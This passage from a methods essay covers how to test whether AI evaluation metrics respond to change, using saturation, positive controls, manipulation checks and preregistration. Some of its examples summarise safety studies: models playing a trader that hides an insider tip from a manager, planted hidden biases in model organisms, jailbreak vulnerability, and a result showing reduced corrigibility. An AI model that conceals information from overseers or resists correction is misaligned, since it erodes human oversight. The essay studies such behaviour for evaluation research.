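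The figure of 29 is probably too high for most purposes. The formula divides by √n instead of n to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, and this makes the scores look much noisier than they are. Suppose the best model gets 60% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth best gets 50%. The index is 0.67, which counts as moderate saturation. With the ordinary standard error, it would be 0.0003. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the ordinary version, it ranked the benchmarks similarly (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same category.

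They also found that benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. This partly follows from the formula, although more questions do make it easier to tell models apart. They found no significant difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and inferred that keeping the questions secret does not prevent saturation. This null result is weak evidence for that conclusion because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

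A benchmark's usefulness in a training experiment depends on how much room the score of the model being trained has to change. A benchmark that no longer separates the best models may still work well for an 8-billion-parameter model that scores 50% on it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) addresses the opposite case of comparing models that are already near the ceiling, and explores ways to get more information from existing benchmarks instead of replacing them.

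### A model that scored zero on everything

Small models often have the opposite problem, a floor effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 2,700 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. They wanted to check that this had not damaged the model's general abilities. But they used the base version, which had not been trained to answer questions, and it scored 0 on every capability benchmark they tried, so damage could not have lowered its scores.

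A score of exactly zero on every test probably means that the model did not answer in the expected format. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guesses in the right format would score about 25%. The practical floor of such a test is therefore usually 25%, and the test can detect little further loss of ability in a model already near that level.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh recognised the problem and switched to versions of the model that could follow instructions. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings for sentences, the original scored 0.77 and the compassion-trained model 0.79, each with a 95% margin of 0.042. If the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of 8. This rules out severe damage to the ability HellaSwag tests, but their broader conclusion that the training had no harmful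 side effects on capabilities needs evidence from more than one benchmark.

They also reported no significant change in power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) or resistance to jailbreaks, but they tested these on the base model. Its scores were above zero, but a model that can't answer ordinary test questions may not have understood these either. On their own separate benchmark, the compassion training did seem to make models less corrigible.

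The power-seeking score fell from 0.334 to 0.321, and the paper gives an uncertainty of 0.002 for each. If those uncertainties are standard errors, the fall is about 4.6 times the standard error of the difference and highly significant, yet the reported p-value is 0.08. One of these figures must be wrong or mean something else, so the result is poor evidence that power-seeking stayed the same.

### Damaged models that look safe

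Losing an ability can also push a safety score to its limit. A model that can only produce single letters can't explain how to make a weapon, so an accurate judge will give it a harmfulness score of zero. Later safety training can't lower that score, so it will appear to do nothing.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) produced models much like this by accident. They fine-tuned four small models on ordinary tasks, including ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions). Some models learned the answer format so thoroughly that they used it for everything, and one replied "FALSE" when asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder.

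Such an answer gives the user no help, but Llama Guard, the automatic judge, labelled it unsafe, along with many other incoherent answers. After training on ARC, the measured harmfulness of Qwen-3-4B rose from 27% to 49%, and that of Qwen-3-8B from 7% to 36%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues concluded that the judge had misclassified a loss of capability as a loss of safety. A different judge could easily have made the opposite mistake. SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, comes with a judge that checks whether an answer contains anything that directly helps with the request. By that rule, a one-word answer should count as safe, and the model would appear to have become safer.

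They advise measuring perplexity whenever fine-tuning might have affected safety. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model (in this case GPT-2) predicts a text, and it is usually high for incoherent text. Measuring it is an easy way to catch a model that has collapsed into outputting single letters, but it would not catch one that writes fluent nonsense.

Coherent models can still give contradictory results. After fine-tuning on grade-school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 requests selected for clearly harmful intent. The same judge scored both benchmarks. A team that had predicted a loss of safety would have found one on BeaverTails-Intent and the opposite on SORRY-Bench. If the team had pooled the two, the changes might have cancelled out and produced a null result.

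Some scoring rules give a high score to a model with no judgement at all. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines R-Judge, which asks models whether 571 records of AI agents at work are safe or unsafe. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If a share π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has precision π and recall 1, so

F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 score of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested. OpenAI's o3-mini, which correctly recognised 97% of the safe records, scored 0.702. If training made o3-mini answer "unsafe" every time, its score would fall by only 0.012, and most researchers would report no change. Checking for floor and ceiling effects would not reveal the problem, because the score is in the middle of its scale, but reporting precision,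 recall and the share of safe records recognised would reveal it.

### Positive controls

A *positive control* is an intervention that should certainly produce a change, included to test whether the experiment can detect one. In the running example, the researchers might train a third group of models on flattering answers, which earlier experiments had shown to raise the score. If the score rises for those models but stays flat after the anti-sycophancy training, a broken scoring script or an unresponsive set of questions becomes a less likely explanation for the flat score. If neither training changes the score, something is probably wrong with the experiment.

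A positive control is meant to show what drug regulators call *assay sensitivity*. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), a guideline agreed with European and Japanese regulators, defines this as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial that finds a difference between treatments has demonstrated this ability, but if a trial was meant to show a difference and found none, there is generally no direct evidence that it could have found one.

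Depression is one of the guideline's examples. Many good trials have shown that standard antidepressants work, but individual trials often fail to show it, because patients given a placebo also improve and the drugs' effects are small or variable. If a new drug does no better than a placebo, the drug may be ineffective, or the trial may have been unable to detect an effective drug. Adding a group that takes an established antidepressant helps distinguish the two.

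The guideline also allows regulators to infer assay sensitivity from a record of similar trials that regularly detected effective drugs, if the new trial was run in the same way. Few alignment metrics have such a record, so researchers usually need to include a positive control in the experiment.

*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) tested whether the format of a written theory affects the program that a language model builds from it, and reported a null for its first hypothesis. Follow-up checks excluded two technical explanations for the null. But the study had no positive control, and the paper acknowledges that nothing established how small an effect its measurements could have detected.

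Positive controls can fail too. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit for contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on a benchmark's test material. Its positive controls required deliberately contaminated models, and the first three attempts failed to implant any contamination. If the researchers had assumed those attempts worked, they would have wrongly concluded that the audit had failed to detect contamination.

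A related problem appears in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026). Its positive control removed part of a small model's internal activity that should have helped it predict a particular concept. The test detected this in 100% and 79% of cases in two layers of one model, but in only 55% and 7% in two layers of another. In 93% of the cases in that last layer, removing the activity harmed predictions of the concept less than other predictions, so the 7% detection rate mostly reflects a failure of the control rather than of the test.

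The study used the control only for the two layers where this rarely happened. That was sensible, but it used the same score to judge whether the control had worked and whether the test had detected it, which could inflate the detection rates. A separate check on the control, like the manipulation check on the main intervention, would avoid this circularity.

### How strong should the control be?

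A drastic intervention can move a score that a moderate one would leave unchanged. Suppose training on thousands of flattering answers raises the sycophancy score from 30% to 90%. The benchmark can evidently register a 60-point rise, but it might still miss the 10-point fall that the researchers predicted. This could easily happen if the benchmark records only each model's most likely answer.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* tested whether models can report on changes to their own internal processing. It included eight ordinary models, none of which did better than the controls, and one model specially trained to report one such signal. The test detected the trained model's reports, which showed that it could detect a strong signal at the place where the training had been applied. The paper does not treat this as evidence that the test would detect a weaker ability in the ordinary models.

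A positive control is better when it includes several strengths. The FDA guideline suggests that drug trials can include several doses of the established drug, and researchers can similarly mix different shares of flattering examples into otherwise neutral training data. If the score rises steadily from the weakest mixture to the strongest, researchers learn roughly how small a change the benchmark can detect. The weak mixtures will need as many questions and seeds as the main experiment, because their effects are just as hard to detect.

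Without such a scale, a null is hard to express in meaningful units. *Excess Separability* (2026) looked for internal signs that models had seen certain texts repeatedly during training, and found none in four comparisons where it expected none. Because it had not measured how the signal grows with the number of repetitions, it concluded only that the signal was undetectable at the test's sensitivity, and could not determine how many repetitions the result ruled out.

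The guideline has a stricter rule for trials that aim to show a new drug is about as good as an old one. The allowed difference between the drugs must be no larger than the smallest effect the old drug reliably has. Otherwise, a useless drug could pass. The equivalent for a metric would be to base claims about sensitivity on the weakest control that reliably moves the score, not on the strongest one.

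### Setting the range in advance

Researchers can also set an acceptable range of scores before the experiment. Chang and colleagues did this in their jailbreak study when they compared models of three sizes. They required every model's average vulnerability to be between 0.1 and 0.9 and its reliability to be at least 0.7.

To measure reliability, they split each model's 20 answers per prompt into two halves, calculated its vulnerability on every prompt from each half, and correlated the two sets of results. Since each half has only ten answers, they then adjusted the correlation r upwards to estimate the reliability of all 20:

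reliability = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

A low value would mean that the differences between prompts were mostly noise. The average may not show this, because a model could have an average vulnerability of 0.5 and still give almost random results on individual prompts.

All 36 models passed, but they did not all have the same room to vary:

| Model size | Average vulnerability | Variance between prompts | Reliability |
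|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | 0.784 | 0.042 | 0.82 to 0.86 |
| 300 million parameters | 0.703 | 0.069 | 0.87 to 0.91 |
| 1 billion parameters | 0.491 | 0.122 | 0.94 to 0.95 |

The smallest models were close enough to the ceiling that their results varied only a third as much between prompts as those of the largest. Chang and colleagues corrected their correlations for sampling noise, but that correction can't restore the missing range. They point out that the narrower range lowers the correlation between small models from different pretraining runs, which makes it harder to compare model sizes. A range check can rule out the worst cases, but an effect may still be easier to detect in some of the models that pass than in others.

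The limits should also leave room for the predicted change. A score of 12% would pass a lower limit of 10%, but it could not fall by 15 points. For the sycophancy benchmark, the researchers might require a starting score of at least 20%, so that a 10-point fall would not bring it close to zero.

The researchers should also look at individual questions. Even among the 1-billion-parameter models, whose average was close to the middle of the scale, about a fifth of the prompts drew either no refusals or only refusals. The sycophancy benchmark could average 30%, well away from both floor and ceiling, because the model always flatters the user on 150 questions and never does on the other 350. Asking each question 20 times before training would show whether this is happening, and therefore for how many of the 500 questions a moderate change is likely to show up in the answers.

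## Manipulation checks

Premise 2 of the argument against a metric is that the intervention changed the construct by at least a stated amount. In the earlier calculation, verifying this premise made a null result from a high-powered experiment much stronger evidence against the metric.

In practice, researchers use the term *manipulation check* for answers to three different questions:

- Did the researchers apply the intervention as specified?
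- Did the model learn the training material?
- Did the construct change?

Only the answer to the last question is direct evidence about premise 2. The other two are still worth asking because they take little effort to answer, and a "no" to either is usually enough to explain a null result.

### From training files to sycophancy

In the sycophancy experiment, a wrong file or setting could prevent the intervention from being applied correctly. For example, the evaluation script might have loaded the original model instead of the fine-tuned copy, which would leave the score flat. To check for such errors, the researchers can compare the two sets of weights, confirm that the models assign different probabilities to the same text, and read some of the training examples exactly as the model received them.

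To find out whether the model learned the material, they can hold back 200 of the examples of polite disagreement. If the replies in those examples become much more probable after training, the model has learned something that extends to new examples of the same kind.

Neither result shows that the model became less sycophantic. It may have learned to disagree only with messages that look like the training examples. Schreiber and Goldstein's models similarly learned to write insecure code first. Some later became misaligned elsewhere, and others never did. Psychologists face the same problem when they try to make people feel that they lack control by asking them to remember an occasion when they had none. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* points out that a manipulation check may show only that people recalled the right sort of event, not that recalling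 it changed how they felt.

The researchers therefore need a test of sycophancy itself. Suppose they write 300 conversations in which the model answers a factual question correctly and the user objects. Human readers, who don't know which model they are reading, mark whether it gives in. The original model gives in in 120 conversations (40%) and the fine-tuned copy in 75 (25%).

Premise 2 specifies an amount, so the check has to show a fall of at least that size, not just a significant difference. Here the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 8 to 22 points, even if the researchers ignore that both models had the same conversations. If the benchmark's developers had said that its score should respond to any fall of at least 5 points, the check would pass comfortably. The check also needs enough statistical power. With 40 conversations instead of 300, it would miss a true fall from 40%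 to 25% about 70% of the time, and the researchers would reject a fine-tune that had worked.

### A prompt that worked and a score that stayed flat

Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026) had to work through these questions after an unexpected null result, reported in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*. They tested a prompt rather than training. Two commercial systems transcribed 19 sides of old cassette interviews from Skagway, Alaska, with and without a prompt that gave the speakers' names, a short biography and a list of 34 local names and terms. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that the prompt would lower the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in a hand-corrected transcript.

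The median change for gpt-4o-transcribe, the system with the steadier results, was a rise of 0.6 points (95% interval −1.1 to +1.0). The other system, gemini-2.5-flash, was too erratic to support a conclusion. On some sides it repeated one passage dozens or thousands of times.

To check whether the prompts had reached the systems, Cochran and colleagues regenerated the expected prompt for each of 420 records and compared its length with the length in the log. All 420 matched, but the log held only lengths, so they could not compare the text. They also looked for traces of the prompt in the transcripts of one interview. Labels with the speakers' names and "hostler", a rare word from the list, appeared only when the prompt had supplied them. The systems had evidently received the prompt and responded to it.

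The word error rate was simply a poor place to look for the response. With the full prompt, gpt-4o-transcribe's error rate on complete phrases from the list fell from 29.0% to 23.0%. Those phrases made up only about 1.2% of the words, so the improvement was worth

6 points × 0.012 ≈ 0.07 points

of overall word error rate. No experiment of this size could have detected that. When Cochran and colleagues reran four of the sides five times each, the difference between having the full prompt and having none ranged from a 10-point improvement to a 25-point deterioration. The scoring rule also deleted speaker labels before it compared transcripts, which removed the most visible effect of the prompt altogether.

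Researchers can therefore use a check that measures the size of a change to correct the prediction, as well as to confirm that the intervention took effect. Nobody who knew about the 0.07 points beforehand would have predicted a visible fall in the word error rate. The null result is weak evidence about whether such prompts do anything, but fairly good evidence that overall word error rate is the wrong metric for testing them.

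The audit has two weaknesses. Cochran and colleagues carried it out after seeing the scores, and it was not in their preregistered plan. The person who compiled the vocabulary list also corrected the reference transcripts, so a system given the list might match his spellings without recognizing the words any better.

### Measuring side effects

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose a fuller set of checks for *model organisms*. These are models that researchers deliberately train to have some behaviour, such as a hidden bias, so that they can test tools for finding it. The usual check is the target-behaviour rate:

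r = share of relevant prompts on which the model shows the behaviour

Wang and colleagues consider a high r necessary but not sufficient. They also require a low r_c, which is the rate of the behaviour on matched prompts that lack the feature meant to trigger it. For example, they trained models to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. If a model made that diagnosis just as often for men, both r and r_c would be high, and the model would have learned to favour the disease regardless of gender.

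The sycophancy check needs the same addition. A model that stops giving in to users who are wrong may also have started rejecting corrections from users who are right. The researchers should include conversations in which the model's first answer is mistaken and the user's objection is correct. If the fine-tuned copy now rejects those objections too, it has become less likely to change its answer whether or not the user is right, and an unchanged score on a sycophancy benchmark would be unsurprising.

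Training can also do damage that neither rate measures. Wang and colleagues compared two small models that each showed the same harmless quirk about 71% of the time. One answered ordinary messages normally, but the other kept repeating itself. They also reviewed eleven earlier works on model organisms. All eleven had measured the target behaviour, but only four had measured general knowledge and none had fully measured the ability to chat.

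This damage seems to affect the tools that researchers test on these models. The logit lens, for example, translates a model's internal activity into the words it points towards. Across 19 models with planted quirks, it revealed the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). The sample is small, and the models also differed in how they were trained, so the damage may not be the cause. The correlation is still a good reason to measure what the training should have left unchanged.

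Their remedy is to mix the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

A lower q preserves more of the original model but weakens the new behaviour. Someone testing a metric could use the same formula to make several models from one training run, each with a different strength of intervention, and see whether the check and the benchmark change together. The behaviour might not change in proportion to q, so they would have to run the check at every value.

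### How different the check should be from the metric

A manipulation check must also be independent of the metric. For psychology, *Quo Vadis, Methodology?* (Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager, 2021) requires that a check use different operations from the outcome measure.

Suppose the benchmark asks for comments on 500 essays and uses a language model to judge them. The researchers check the training with 300 new essays and the same judge. If the judge fails to detect most improvements, both scores will stay flat. The researchers will conclude that the training failed, and the benchmark will stay in use despite its bad scoring rule.

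A manipulation check that shares the benchmark's format can wrongly suggest that training worked. If most of the sycophantic answers in a yes-or-no benchmark are "yes", a model that has only learned to answer "no" more often will seem less sycophantic, both on the benchmark and on a check in the same format. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) illustrates how much format can matter. It describes an experiment on moral dilemmas in which changing the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences.

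In both examples, the check and the metric agree because they share a feature, and this agreement hides a fault in the metric. If the check instead measures a different construct from the metric, the two disagree even when neither is faulty. For example, training might remove the compliments that the check counts but not the uncritical agreement that the benchmark measures. Passing the check would then give no information about whether the benchmark score should have changed.

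So the researchers want to measure the same part of the construct in another way. The 300 conversations do this reasonably well because they test agreement under pressure, as the benchmark does, but use free conversation instead of yes-or-no questions and human readers instead of an answer key.

### Doubts about the check itself

Nobody has validated the 300 conversations either. A model may give in because it is unsure of the facts, so the check may partly measure confidence. Defenders of the benchmark could fairly ask why anyone should trust an unvalidated check over the benchmark. The researchers could validate the check against another measure, but that measure would need validating too, and so on indefinitely.

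When a single check disagrees with the metric, it is hard to say which is wrong unless one has a much better record than the other. Several checks with different weaknesses make a stronger case, because a mistake that explains one check's result will probably not explain the others.

A rough calculation shows how many checks might be enough. Suppose that each check passes 90% of the time if sycophancy fell by the required amount and 20% of the time if it did not, and that the checks err independently. As before, the researchers start 70% confident in both the training and the metric, and the experiment has 95% power.

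| Checks passed | Belief that the training worked, before the benchmark is run | Belief in the metric after a null |
|---|---|---|
| None attempted | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| One | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| Two | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Three | Over 0.99 | 0.12 |
| Training certain to have worked | 1.00 | 0.11 |

Two checks provide most of the benefit of certainty, and checks beyond the third add little. This holds only if the checks' errors are independent. If the second check always passes when the first does, belief in the metric stays at 0.24 however many times the researchers repeat the check with new questions.

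Researchers can reasonably stop adding checks when no single plausible mistake could explain all the passing results. For sycophancy, they might also compare the model's praise for essays with experienced teachers' marks, and count how often it corrects false assumptions in users' questions. A model that had become more negative about everything could still pass all three checks. The conversations in which the user is right would reveal this, so they are probably more useful than a fourth test of disagreement.

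Requiring a fine-tune to pass several checks means that some successful ones will be rejected. If each of three independent checks passes 90% of the time after successful training, all three will pass only 73% of the time. A team that requires all three will therefore reject more than a quarter of its successful fine-tunes.

### The dispute in psychology

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether manipulation checks are worth having, and many experiments lack good ones. Chester and Lasko (2020), in *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, coded 348 manipulations from the 2017 issues of a leading journal. Researchers had created the great majority for the study at hand. About two-fifths had no evidence of validity beyond looking right, and most of the checks consisted of a single self-report question. Fiedler et al. found some kind of check in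 half of 143 experiments published in the same journal a year later. They judged that only 6% of the experiments had a genuine check, meaning one that did more than test whether participants remembered the instructions or hint at the desired answer.

In *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks*, Fayant, Sigall and colleagues (2017) argue that psychology needs fewer manipulation checks. They build on a 1998 paper by Sigall and Mills, who reason roughly as follows. Suppose an experiment makes a speaker more likeable, and the audience is more easily persuaded. Ratings confirm that people liked the speaker more. But the speaker may also have seemed more important, and the likeability ratings can't show which of these persuaded the audience. If the ratings hadn't changed, they might just have been a bad measure of likeability, so a failed check wouldn't show that importance was responsible either.

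Fayant and colleagues worry that manipulation checks make researchers too confident. They surveyed 101 researchers at a conference, and about 78% thought a well-designed experiment needs a check. Half read a summary of an experiment with a successful check, and the rest read the same summary without the check. Average confidence in the conclusion was 5.12 out of 10 with the check and 4.53 without, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). The result is compatible with a moderate effect on confidence or with none, so it doesn't show that checks mislead researchers.

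Gruijters is more critical in *Making inferential leaps* (2022), which calls manipulation checks uninformative at best and more likely to weaken the test of a hypothesis. Passing a check does not establish that the construct caused the result. The paper recommends that researchers focus on showing that a manipulation is specific to its construct and on casting doubt on rival explanations.

Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, object instead that a check can change the people who take it. In one experiment they describe, making people sad lowered their satisfaction with life in general, but asking them first how they felt removed the effect, so the check itself created a null result. They found checks in a third of 614 papers, and 88% of the papers with checks relied on verbal questions that always came at the same point. They prefer pilot tests and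 measures of behaviour. Fiedler and colleagues agree that a clumsy check can do harm, but think researchers can always devise a better one.

Much of this dispute concerns experiments that found an effect. Sigall and Mills made an exception for experiments that found none, where a passed check may rule out a failed manipulation. Fayant and colleagues accept that others see value in this but consider the benefit fairly small, because the check may have responded to something that merely changed along with the construct. When training is used to test a metric, however, null results are the main case.

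### Which objections apply to language models

Hauser and colleagues' main objection mostly doesn't apply to models. Researchers can run the check on one copy of the fine-tuned model and the benchmark on an identical copy, and nothing that happens to the first can affect the second. Psychologists can only approximate this with separate groups of people. *Do Health Messages Come from Mars or Venus?*, a study of health communication, moved its checks into pilot tests after participants tired of the combined questionnaire, but the people in a pilot are different from those in the main experiment.

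A manipulation check can be kept separate from the main question even partway through a conversation. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) saved each model's state after it had read a scenario and restored that state before every question, so the answer to a check could not influence the answer to the main question.

The check can still interfere if researchers use it to make decisions. If they save ten copies of a model during training and keep the one that does best on the 300 conversations, its score will probably be partly due to luck, and they will expect too large a fall on the benchmark. They should test the chosen copy again on new conversations and base their prediction on the new score.

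Fayant and colleagues' objection fully applies here. Training a model on polite disagreement may also make it more stubborn, more negative or less fluent, and any of these changes could help it pass a check on sycophancy. Wang and colleagues' tests of what should not have changed partly address this problem, as does a control model given the same amount of neutral training. Those tests are also close to what Gruijters recommends in place of manipulation checks. The check itself may also be unreliable, as it may be in studies of people.

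### Reporting a failed check

Shkolnikov's study is also a good example of what to do when a check fails. Two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played an automated trader that had bought shares after a tip about a secret merger. A manager then asked whether the trader had known about the merger, and Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the answer that concealed the tip.

The prompts varied whether Amy already knew about the tip and whether admitting to it would cost Alpha its profits. Separate questions, such as whether naming the source would lose the profits, checked whether the models had taken in these facts. When admitting to the tip would not affect the profits, the preference for concealment was higher if Amy did not already know about the tip than if she did, by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. Shkolnikov treats this as evidence that the models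 responded to what Amy knew.

The checks on the profits fell below the required standard. Under the original rules, Shkolnikov would not have reported the comparison. The revised rule was to report it but not treat it as evidence of whether profits matter to the models. If a model had not understood which answer would cost money, its answers could not show whether profits mattered to it.

Shkolnikov does not follow this rule entirely. Telling Alpha to maximise returns raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the profits, and by 3 points when it forfeited them. Shkolnikov labels this comparison exploratory because of the failed checks, but later uses it to argue that the models were not simply pursuing Alpha's stated goal. A model that misunderstood the payoffs might have behaved the same way while trying to pursue that goal.

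The earlier arithmetic supports declining to interpret such results. If the sycophancy training fails a check with the error rates assumed above, belief that the training worked falls from 0.70 to 0.23. A flat benchmark score then lowers belief in the metric only from 0.70 to 0.65. The score is still worth publishing, because the check may have been wrong and a better one could later change how the score should be interpreted.

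Researchers seldom publish failed manipulation checks. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of experiments on moral judgement, includes 58 effect sizes from studies with at least one manipulation check, and the studies reported a successful check for 56 of them. It seems more likely that some researchers left out failed checks or never published those studies than that the manipulations are so reliable.

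In a follow-up on what Amy believed, Shkolnikov's first run failed its checks. Shkolnikov recorded it as a failed run, revised the prompts and tried again, with partial success. Researchers whose sycophancy training fails its check should likewise improve the training, test it on new conversations, and leave the benchmark alone until the training passes.

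## Preregistered predictions

When a benchmark's score stays flat, its developers can search the auxiliary assumptions for one that nobody checked and blame that. A critic can test the benchmark in five ways and publish only the test it failed. Neither has to lie, and someone who reads only the finished paper can't tell that either has done this.

Suppose a critic runs five independent tests of a metric, each with 80% power, and reports a null result if any test gives one. If the metric is valid and the training worked, the chance of at least one null is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the metric is invalid, the chance is almost 100%. A reader who began 70% confident in the metric, and who knows how the critic picked the test, should still be 61% confident after seeing the null. If the critic had run a single test and named it beforehand, the same null would have lowered the reader's confidence to 33%.

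*Preregistration* means recording, before a study begins, what you will do and what you expect to find. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) recommends it for research on language technology. Researchers enter their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a site such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which time-stamps the entry. They can still change the plan, as long as they report what they changed and why.

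### What to fix in advance

To register a study on AsPredicted, researchers state whether any data exist yet, what their hypothesis is, how they will measure and analyse the outcome, which observations they will exclude, and how many they will collect. The first question is hard to answer in studies of language models because the benchmark is often already public. Van Miltenburg and colleagues think registration is usually still worthwhile if the models' outputs and scores do not exist yet. A team running a training experiment can easily meet this condition by registering before it trains the models.

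A test of a metric needs a few things that the form does not ask for, because a null is one of its main possible outcomes. The entry should fix:

- the direction of the predicted change and the smallest change that would count
- the number of seeds and questions, and whether anyone may add more
- the validity gates, which are conditions that must hold before anyone scores the prediction as passed or failed
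- the reading of every possible outcome

An entry for the sycophancy benchmark might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Already known | The original model scores 30%. Pilot runs suggest a standard deviation between seeds of 3 points. We have piloted no other benchmark. |
| Prediction | Models trained on polite disagreement score at least 10 points lower than models with the same amount of neutral training. |
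| Models | Three groups of five seeds: polite disagreement, neutral text, and a weak dose of flattery. Nobody adds or drops a seed after seeing a score. |
| Questions | All 500, asked once each, with the published scoring script. |
| Gate 1: room to move | The neutral models average between 20% and 80%. |
| Gate 2: manipulation check | In 300 conversations where the user is wrong, the disagreement models give in less often than the neutral ones. The whole 95% interval for the difference lies above 5 points. |
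| Gate 3: side effects | In 300 conversations where the user is right, the disagreement models accept the correction at most 5 points less often. |
| Gate 4: positive control | The weak dose of flattery raises the score significantly. |
| Order of work | We judge all four gates before running the benchmark on the disagreement models. |

The entry then lists the verdicts:

| Verdict | 95% interval for the fall in score | Reading |
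|---|---|---|
| Passed | Lies above zero and reaches at least 10 points | Supports the metric |
| Failed | Lies below 10 points and does not lie above zero | Counts against the metric for this kind of change |
| Smaller than predicted | Lies between zero and 10 points | The score responds, but less than the prediction requires |
| Inconclusive | Includes both zero and 10 points | No verdict; we report the interval |
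| Unscoreable | Any, if a gate fails | No verdict; we may repair the experiment and repeat it once, and will report both attempts |

With five seeds per group, the interval should extend about 5.5 points on either side of the observed fall. A fall of 4 points would therefore fail, and a fall of 6 would pass. The team has about a 95% chance of reaching the right verdict if the true fall is either zero or 10 points. If the standard deviation between seeds were 5 points instead of 3, any observed fall between 2 and 8 points would be inconclusive.

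It makes sense to debate the 10-point threshold with the benchmark's developers before training starts, since they are the most likely to object later. They should see the entry at that point. If they think a 5-point fall would be enough to vindicate their benchmark, this experiment is too small, because it would rule out a 5-point fall only about 45% of the time even if the score never moved.

### Passed, failed or unscoreable

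The "unscoreable" verdict comes from *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026), a study of how small language models learn grammatical rules and then lose them. Its main example is choosing between "he" and "she". After "Sue cried because", a model that follows the rule continues with "she", even though "he" is more common in the training text overall. An 11.5-million-parameter model trained on web text chose correctly on 94% of such items by step 925 of training and on almost none by step 3,500. Models kept the rule when they were trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories with many more examples of it.

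Li and Sreedhar thought that a rule survives if the training text supports it often enough, and they tested this by editing the text. In TinyStories they changed "she" to "he" after girls' names, to destroy the rule. In the web text they added sentences that follow the rule, to restore it. Besides accuracy, they measured a margin:

margin = average of (log probability of "she" − log probability of "he") after girls' names

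A positive margin means that the model prefers the pronoun that the rule requires.

Li and Sreedhar set two kinds of gate. The *instrument gate* tested whether a measurement was working. A run's margin counted only if it had reached 0.5 at some point in training, and a group of three seeds needed at least two such runs. A low final margin would mean little if the margin had never registered the rule. The *intervention gate* tested whether an edit had done wider damage. They tracked four unrelated sets of grammar items, and if an edit damaged two or more of them, they gave no verdict on the pronoun rule, because the model might have become worse at grammar in general.

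Of 42 registered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable, six because of a problem with an instrument and two because of the intervention gate. The pass rate among scored predictions was 65%. It would have been 52% if all eight unscoreable predictions had failed and 71% if all eight had passed, so treating them as unscoreable did not change the overall result much. Li and Sreedhar recorded near misses as failures, including one that missed by 0.008.

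As they had predicted, flipping every relevant "she" made all three models lose the rule. They had also predicted that the rule would recover in web text once they added as much support as it has in TinyStories, but no model recovered it at that dose or at three times that dose. The margin did turn positive at the matched dose, as predicted, but only to 0.16, compared with 2.4 or more in the models that kept the rule.

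Timing was an obvious possible explanation for this failure. Li and Sreedhar had spread the new sentences evenly through training, so about a third of them arrived after the rule had already collapsed. Before training any model to test this explanation, they recorded it in a dated amendment with its own predictions. They then put all the new sentences into the first 2,400 of 4,400 steps, and again no model recovered. One model chose the right pronoun every time while the extra sentences lasted, then lost the rule when they stopped. Blaming an assumption after a failed prediction was reasonable here because they turned the explanation into a new prediction, which also failed.

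### Can gates become excuses?

People can also use gates to avoid an unwelcome result. Suppose there are five plausible gates, and a sound experiment has an independent 10% chance of failing each. If defenders of the metric can choose a gate after seeing the score, they will find a failed one 41% of the time.

Registering all five gates would not lower that figure, but it would apply the gates to favourable results too, so the defenders would also lose 41% of those. This gives a team a reason to register only the gates it needs. Li and Sreedhar once lost favourable results this way. At a middle dose of their edit, the rule stopped working in all three models and the margin turned negative, which would have counted as two correct predictions. But two of the three models had also lost the ability to choose between "a" and "an", so neither prediction could be scored.

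Their instrument gate is more open to abuse, because it uses the same margin as some of the predictions. An ineffective dose is less likely than an effective one to lift the margin to 0.5, so the gate will tend to remove failures. At three times the matched dose, the average final margin was −0.28 and no run passed the gate, so the margin prediction for that dose could not be scored. Without the gate, it would probably have failed. The damage was small, because the prediction about the models' behaviour did not depend on this gate and did fail. It could be much worse in a test of a metric, where a gate that required the disagreement models' benchmark score to have moved would exclude every null result. The gates in the sample entry therefore use other models or other measurements.

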